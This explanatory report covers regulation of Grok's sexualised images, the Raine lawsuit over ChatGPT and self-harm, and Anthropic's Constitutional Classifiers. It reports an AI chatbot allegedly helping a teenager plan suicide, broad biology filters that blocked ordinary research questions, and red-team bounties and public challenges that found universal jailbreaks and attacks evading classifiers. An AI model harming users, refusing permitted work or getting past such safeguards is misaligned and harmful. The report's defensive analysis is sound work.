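In late 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in a separate case that does not settle anything about Grok. The fine was partly because the site's blue checkmarks could mislead users. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. In July, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules in that case, according to *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (MediaPost, 2026).

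One dispute is whether X should have included Grok in its risk assessments. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X could not leave it out. If the Commission disagrees, other platforms could avoid scrutiny by treating a built-in chatbot as a separate product. AI Forensics notes that the law did not cover Grok's own website and apps, where the most explicit pictures were, so even a decision against X on this point would not reach them.

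#### Privacy regulators

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI violated the country's privacy law. The commissioner recommended that they suspend the image tool until they had proper safeguards, but the companies did not agree, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

The British and Irish data-protection regulators opened their own inquiries in February 2026, and neither appears to have announced a decision. Data-protection law could be useful here because it requires a company to have a lawful basis for processing somebody's photograph. That requirement can apply even when nobody shared the resulting picture, or when the picture is humiliating but not explicit.

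#### The EU ban on nudification

Since December 2, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI systems to make sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Act's maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A general image generator is harder to regulate than an app that advertises its ability to undress people, because most people use the generator for other things and no filter catches everything. The law therefore calls for providers to take reasonable safety measures, and critics mainly object that it doesn't define "reasonable".

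Even OpenAI's layered checks let a few forbidden sexual images through, and a regulator might accept that as reasonable. A system that undresses strangers in photos on request, without a jailbreak, would presumably fail any sensible standard. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as a tool that blocks bikinis but allows leotards, or one that refuses at first but complies when the user rewords the request.

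A vague standard has an advantage. If the law had required a particular filter or a fixed level of recall, companies could have complied by passing a weak test and then stopped improving. But until regulators publish guidance or decide cases, small developers will struggle to know how much protection is enough.

The ban fills a gap left by the platform rules because it applies to AI systems, so it should cover Grok's app and website as well as its account on X. But Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new law more than it needed to enforce the existing one. The existing law already required the company to assess and reduce the risk from pictures that Grok posted publicly on X, though it did much less about those made privately in the app.

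#### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of a person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

The Act would have helped with only some of Grok's pictures. Its definition of an intimate picture covers nudity, sexual acts and some images involving sexual fluids, so it generally excludes a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini. Its main offence is publishing a picture, so it doesn't cover one that somebody makes in the app and keeps. The duty to remove pictures had not yet taken effect in January, and it applies only after a victim finds a picture and reports it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it.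 At the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate of about 190 a minute, Grok would have posted nearly 550,000 more sexualised pictures in that time.

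## Raine v. OpenAI: self-harm content that was detected but not stopped

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the company never stopped a conversation. They have not yet proved these claims in court. The case concerns what a provider should do after its classifier detects harmful content, whereas Grok's sexualised pictures spread because xAI let through images that an ordinary classifier could have caught.

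### What the parents say the system recorded

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, makes allegations about the period from September 2024, when Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, to the day he died.

| Alleged record | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages that scored above 90% | 23 |
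| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last photograph | 0% |
| Conversations stopped | None |

If these figures are right, more than half the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the system was set to flag fairly weak signs of self-harm. A system that intervened only on scores above 90% would have intervened 23 times.

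The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified injuries in photographs that Adam uploaded in March and early April. The 0% score for his last photograph came from OpenAI's Moderation API, the company's classifier for developers. That photograph followed months of conversation about suicide, which a classifier that receives only a picture cannot take into account.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems tracked all this in real time. But anyone can run saved messages through the Moderation API, so some of the scores may come from an analysis after Adam's death. Those scores would show what OpenAI's classifier could detect, but not what ChatGPT's monitoring did at the time. The figure of 377 also doesn't separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's replies.

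The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have intervened, because ChatGPT already refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books and had once refused to draw a public figure for Adam. These refusals show that OpenAI could block an answer, but they are weaker evidence that it should have ended the whole conversation, since a user in distress who is cut off loses much more than a user who can't get a picture.

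### Scoring, blocking, changing the answer and alerting a person

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they no longer want to be alive. A classifier can score the message, but the score alone doesn't change what the user sees. The provider can block the message or the reply and show a notice instead. It can also have the chatbot respond with support and a helpline number and withhold anything dangerous. Or it can alert a person, such as a trained reviewer or a parent, who may be able to help in ways that a chatbot can't.

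OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described the company's safeguards. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. The models also directed people who expressed suicidal intent to helplines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. If a classifier found that a reply went against this training, the system was supposed to block the reply, with stricter protection for minors.

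Under this design, a flagged message should usually change the answer rather than end the conversation, so the 377 flags are not evidence of 377 failures. A kind reply that gives a helpline number is a proper response to a flagged message, and a classifier might flag that reply too because it discusses suicide. The more serious allegation is that some of ChatGPT's replies helped Adam plan his death. An output filter should have blocked those replies regardless of how the system scored his messages.

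OpenAI handled threats to other people differently. A small team reviewed those conversations and could refer imminent threats to the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy, so even a perfect classifier would not have led to a police referral for Adam.

A policy that allows referrals to the authorities doesn't guarantee them. Families of people killed or injured in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are also suing OpenAI. They allege that it had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

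#### The dispute over OpenAI's rules

The Raines allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm twice. By their account, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss the subject, but in May 2024 OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. According to the plaintiffs' summary, *News Alert* (2025), this changed their case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct.

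The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, still required it to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources, but also told it to assume that users had good intentions. A model can stay in a conversation and still refuse to give dangerous information, as helpline counsellors do. So the change from refusal to support doesn't by itself explain the replies the parents describe. The instruction to assume good intentions may have mattered more, if it led the model to treat dangerous questions as innocent.

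### OpenAI's answer and the coordinated cases

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

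OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

More than 100 referrals could be consistent with everything the parents allege, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous help in the next. But the count suggests that ChatGPT often detected the risk, which makes any harmful replies harder to explain as a failure of detection.

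OpenAI also blamed misuse, noting that its terms of use prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of facts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The terms may help OpenAI in court, but they are a poor safeguard for a teenager in crisis. OpenAI's filing also called the use "unforeseeable", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it had trained models for such conversations since 2023. The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said OpenAI had ignored the claim that it rushed GPT-4o to market, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

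In February 2026, a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman took over the cases and in August approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

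The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families could argue that a moderation system whose flags led to no action was a design defect, for which OpenAI can be liable even if it was not careless. If it is a service, they would probably have to show negligence, and the flags would matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

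State governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight chiefly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe.

### Why single messages can look harmless

A person's risk can rise over weeks without any one message being alarming. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in danger, and that users in danger are twice as likely as others to send a certain kind of gloomy message. If each message is independent evidence, the odds that a user is in danger after $n$ such messages are

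$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{999}\times 2^{\,n}$$

After one message, the chance is about 0.2%, too low for any sensible threshold to flag. After ten, the odds are 1,024 to 999, or a chance of about 51%. A system that scores each message separately would give the tenth the same score as the first.

A provider can't multiply the odds like this because real messages are not independent. A novelist working on a sad chapter might send all ten in an afternoon. A rough count can still help. According to the complaint's figures, Adam's flagged messages rose about tenfold in four months, and a program that counted flags per week could have detected the increase without a better classifier.

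### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI also acknowledged in its August 2025 post that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could "degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not say in the post how often this happened. A company that tests only short exchanges would miss the problem, and the people most at risk may be those who talk to a chatbot for hours. Adam's parents allege that by March 2025 he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

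A separate output filter should be a good defence here because it can check the last reply as strictly as the first, but OpenAI said its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious the content was and failed to block it. A filter that checks replies one at a time also can't detect when an ordinary-looking answer is dangerous for this user.

Starting a new chat can also hide the risk because the model may no longer have the earlier messages. OpenAI said in the same post that it was looking for ways to make its safeguards work across several conversations.

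### What OpenAI has changed

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A flag can therefore lead to a more careful answer without ending the chat. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them can receive safety notifications about their teenager, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By February 2026, OpenAI was also testing its models on long simulated conversations about mental health.

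Age prediction software estimates a user's age, so OpenAI can use it to apply its stricter rules for under-18s to teenagers who haven't given their age, though it will sometimes mistake an adult for a minor. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16, so his case may not have required a prediction.

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name a friend, relative or carer whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact receives a message explaining how to help. ChatGPT may also encourage the user to call the emergency services, but the user has to make the call.

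#### Measured effects

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that responses that fell short of the company's standards dropped by 65% to 80% after a later update, made with more than 170 mental health experts.

In May 2026, OpenAI described giving the model short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier context, the change that best addresses risk that builds slowly. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries.

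These are large improvements, but they don't show how often ChatGPT still responds badly. If 39% is the relative increase in the share of safe responses, at most 72% of responses were safe before, because 1.39 times 72% is about 100%. At least 28% of the earlier responses in the test would then have been unsafe. The test cases were probably much harder than typical conversations, so this rate would not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI also judged the responses by its own standards, and none of these figures measures whether users came to less harm.

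The summaries can contain mistakes. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary recorded that a user was suicidal when the user had asked about a friend, the error could affect later conversations.

The newer lawsuits include cases over deaths that happened after some of these changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Parents are unlikely to set up controls if they aren't worried, and Mathias's father told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

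### When a provider should step in

The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors, and automatically end any conversation that turns to methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The last demand is narrower than a ban on discussing suicide, so users could still say how they felt. But it would cut off some nurses, researchers and novelists, and it could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to unless the system connected them to a helpline. The system could avoid leaving them alone by withholding the dangerous information and continuing to talk, but only if it kept refusing throughout a long conversation.

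The case for alerting somebody is strongest when the user is a child and the warning signs have built up for weeks. A parent can stay with the child and call a doctor. But a mistaken alert can reveal something private, and some parents would respond with anger or violence. Teenagers who expect ChatGPT to tell their parents may also stop confiding in it, or switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

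False alarms would be common, as with other rare harms. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If OpenAI wrongly sent an alert about one in 100,000 of them each week, it would send more than 9,000 mistaken alerts. Having trained staff check each case first should prevent many of these, but it would mean that strangers read users' conversations.

A provider can set a different threshold for each type of response. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a weak sign of risk is enough. Sending a case to a reviewer should require more evidence, such as a steep rise in flagged messages, and contacting a relative or the police should require even more. Trusted Contact avoids part of the privacy problem because the user chooses the person in advance. It will miss adults who never sign up, including some who are too isolated to have anyone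 to name.

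## Weapons instructions and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Companies can filter weapons instructions more strictly than conversations about suicide, where cutting off a person in crisis may leave them worse off. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent does much less harm. Companies apply their strictest filters to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where one successful misuse could kill many people. Anthropic described its filters for these subjects, called Constitutional Classifiers, in papers from January 2025 and January 2026.

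*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an amateur would need from a model to build such a weapon. The model's answers would have to be detailed, cover nearly every step of a long process, and be reliable, because an amateur can't check the science. A universal jailbreak could provide all of this, so the researchers designed their system mainly to prevent such jailbreaks.

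### How the first system learned what to block

The developers begin with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Their chemical-weapons constitution allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. An accompanying post, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the list of permitted subjects, the filter blocks too many harmless questions.

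A language model without refusal training then writes questions for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword these conversations, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks to add to the collection. The developers include harmless questions written by contractors so the filter learns what ordinary requests look like. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples.

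Finally, the developers train two language models on this material: an input classifier, which checks the user's request, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as the main model generates it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The system can't take back a decision to stop, so what matters is the highest estimate so far:

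$$s_t = \max(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the estimate after token $t$. Suppose the first four estimates are 0.02, 0.05, 0.71 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.60. The answer stops at the third token, even though the fourth estimate would have been below the threshold. A single mistaken high estimate can therefore cut off a harmless answer. To prepare the classifier for this, the developers begin training with the separate estimates and gradually switch to the running maximum.

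### 3,000 hours of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons and protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An automated grader compared each answer with what the model would write without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as that version.

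About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that range. The participants submitted 113 reports, of which nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

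Some of these partial successes were probably less useful than they seemed, because long answers could earn points from the grader by including a lot of loosely related technical detail. The questions also varied in difficulty. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest, but only four contained answers to the hardest, so the same filter could have seemed much stronger or weaker on a test with different questions.

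A software fault outside the classifier made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the system then sent up to 128 more tokens, about 100 words, before it stopped.

The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses so much will stop many attacks, so the result showed that people could build a very resistant filter but didn't show that anyone would want to use it.

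#### What each part contributed

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training only | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. Refusal training made little difference, but the input classifier stopped most of the remaining harmful answers. An improved version of the system did better on these prompts while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But nobody had designed attacks specifically for that version, which gave it an advantage.

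#### From partial answers to a weapon

The most successful attacker got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. To illustrate what this could mean for a real project, the researchers assume that somebody has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If a project needs ten steps and fails without a detailed answer to every one, the chance of success is

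$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. For 20 steps, it is about one in 27,000. These numbers show why a filter that leaks many answers can still protect against an amateur. The real reduction is probably smaller, because a person can retry a failed step or find the missing information in a textbook. The researchers present their own calculation only as an illustration.

### A version that people could use

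The best-known results come from a later version of the system, which covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. The developers expanded the list of permitted subjects and adjusted the thresholds to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They then tested this version with about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
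| Increase in refusals on ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The test included only attacks with some chance of working, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed on a model without refusal training. The 86% success rate therefore does not mean that most jailbreaks worked on Claude at the time. Refusal training still did poorly, stopping only 14% of the attacks tested.

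The rise in refusals amounted to about 19 in 5,000 real conversations and was not statistically significant. People who asked about chemistry noticed the filter more than others. The filter also raised running costs by almost a quarter, which was a bigger obstacle for a company that answers millions of questions, most of them unrelated to weapons.

These figures are for a different version of the system than the one people attacked for 3,000 hours. The earlier version withstood those attacks but refused 44% of traffic. The practical version was tested mainly with machine-written prompts.

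### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a chemical-weapons version of the classifiers online for a week and let people attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one at each successive level. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model.

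Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close to finding one, but had to supply parts of an answer to pass the final level. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while somebody making a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate accounts that kept setting them off and update the classifiers. On the other hand, participants had only a week and a modest prize as motivation, while a hostile government could spend far longer.

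Testers had put a similar amount of effort into the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the two systems covered different subjects and were tested with different questions, but it suggests that the prototype was hard to jailbreak partly because it refused so much.

### Checking the request and the answer together

In later tests, Anthropic found attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. The original system was vulnerable to these because its output classifier never received the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive designs that addressed this problem and the amount of computation the filter required.

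These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An amateur who got past the filter this way would receive many wrong answers and have no easy way to recognise them. But the researchers worried that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less, because one of these attacks had already reduced it less than the other.

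The first new design used a single exchange classifier in place of separate input and output classifiers. It checks the request, then keeps checking the request and answer together as the model writes. Attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the filter required 50% more computation.

The next design saved money by using two stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which made the final decision. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, its false alarms cost only some computing. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the smaller one costs a third of that, the average cost is

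$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage uses more than three-quarters of this compute because it has to check everything. The researchers therefore looked for a way to do the first check with much less.

### The linear probe

A language model uses its activations (its internal numbers) to choose the next token and normally then discards them. A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the exchange is harmful. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

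$$z_t = w\cdot\psi_t + b \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training sets only $w$ and $b$, and leaves the main model unchanged.

In an invented example with three activations, the weights are (1, 0.5, 2) and the constant is −3. If the activations are (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2.5 and $z$ is −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%. If the next token's activations are (3, 1, 1), $z$ rises to 2.5 and the probability rises to 92%. Anthropic's probe works the same way but combines activations from every layer of the model.

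This takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a small separate language model used as a classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Avoiding false alarms from single words

A probe that acted on every token separately would often stop an answer because of one alarming word. The researchers therefore average $z$ over 16 tokens during training:

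$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 tokens have a $z$ of −4 and one has a $z$ of 6, the average is about −3.4, which gives a probability of 3%. If all 16 have a $z$ of 1, the probability is 73%. Steady, moderate evidence therefore raises the average more than one extreme token does. In use, the system saves memory by keeping a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

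Training also has to deal with harmful conversations that begin innocently. Suppose two conversations open with the same ten sentences about farming, and only one later turns to weapons. The training data labels each conversation as a whole, so the same opening appears once as harmful and once as harmless. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for those sentences. To prevent this, the researchers weight the probe's error at each token by

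$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $w_t$ is the weight for token $t$ and the sum covers all the tokens in the exchange. If an exchange had only two tokens, with averages of −4 and 2, the second would receive 99.8% of the weight. The probe learns mostly from the places where it suspects harm, so it can treat the farming as harmless without penalty. Confident false alarms also receive a lot of weight, which discourages them.

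#### The finished system

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attackers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, so using it alone would have caused problems for scientists.

The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, as OpenAI's prompt and image filters did. Anthropic's final system uses both. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

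$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a score of 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives −3, which suggests no harm, the final score is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. The threshold determines whether the system blocks the answer.

Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 exchanges for every one it flagged.

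### The four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. "Last generation" is their own version of the original design, with separate input and output classifiers.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
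|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The researchers report a 40-fold reduction in compute. This is right if the baseline is the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four (150 divided by 3.5 is about 43). Compared with the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large enough to matter economically. Anthropic says the finished system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

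The choice of baseline matters more for refusals. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table shows that the last-generation system refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%, and that both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final design's clear advantage is that it costs less to run. Some of the flagged requests may also have been harmful, so wrongful refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

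#### How much safer the final design is

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Four attacks on the previous generation had done that, after an average of 27 hours' work.

One high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts is little to base a ranking on. At the last generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but if attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. At the two-classifier design's rate, the chance would be about 48%, so the table gives hardly any evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to defeat. The researchers also changed the rewards and half the questions partway through the series, and the designs protected different Claude models.

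A bounty may also fail to attract the best attackers. The bounty on the two-classifier design turned up no attack that got fully detailed answers to every question, but experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Although Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, it is a good reason not to treat a bounty that finds no such attack as proof that a system is secure.

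### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

Since launching ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI has monitored for biological risks in two stages, using a fast classifier backed by a slower reasoning model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage detects a topic, while Anthropic's is designed to detect the attack.

A topic classifier only has to recognise the subject of a conversation, which is usually easier than recognising bad intentions. But it also sends every harmless biology question to the slower model, so the system costs more to run if many users are students or doctors. Anthropic's probe can pass on fewer exchanges, but it has to make a harder judgement. In both systems, the slower model checks only what the first stage passes on. If a fast classifier recognised 95% of dangerous conversations and the slower model caught 90% of those, the pair would catch only 85.5%.

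OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent scored 84%, and Anthropic's first system stopped over 95% of jailbreaks. These figures don't show that Anthropic's system was better, because each company wrote its own test, on different subjects. Anthropic's figure also includes jailbreaks stopped by refusal training, while OpenAI's covers only the monitor.

The companies' methods have since become more alike, as OpenAI now also monitors activations in higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's test of Astra specifically measured wrongful refusals of biology questions. Anthropic's 0.05% figure covers all traffic, so it is little help in estimating how often the filter blocks working biologists.

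### Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved users

In 2026 Anthropic began to release its most capable model in two forms, which share the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5, launched on June 9, was for the general public and had strong filters. Mythos 5 had some of those filters lifted and was for a small group of approved organisations. Less than three months before Fable 5's launch, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

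Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, because models had become better at practical science and well-resourced groups might want help with risky research. Mythos 5 was good at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5's filters therefore covered most biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity.

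When a filter was triggered, Fable 5's system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user, instead of refusing. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. These handoffs happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch because of a US export-control directive prompted by a jailbreak of Fable 5. Both models were available again by July 1, and a new classifier blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

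#### Complaints from researchers

The broad filters annoyed people with ordinary questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the system would redirect questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The restriction was more awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model partly for drug discovery. One person joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't say how babies are made, and some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

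*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the updated system redirected about 85% fewer biology questions.

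Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 in that role. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. Useful and dangerous biology are hard to separate. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

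Anthropic said that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% came only from better accuracy or partly from accepting more risk.

#### Checking the person

No classifier can tell from a question about a virus whether the user works for a vaccine company, so Anthropic checks the user. It introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, that gives approved professionals a version of Mythos with filters suited to their research. All the other filters stay in place, so approved biologists don't automatically get the cybersecurity abilities, which a separate programme covers.

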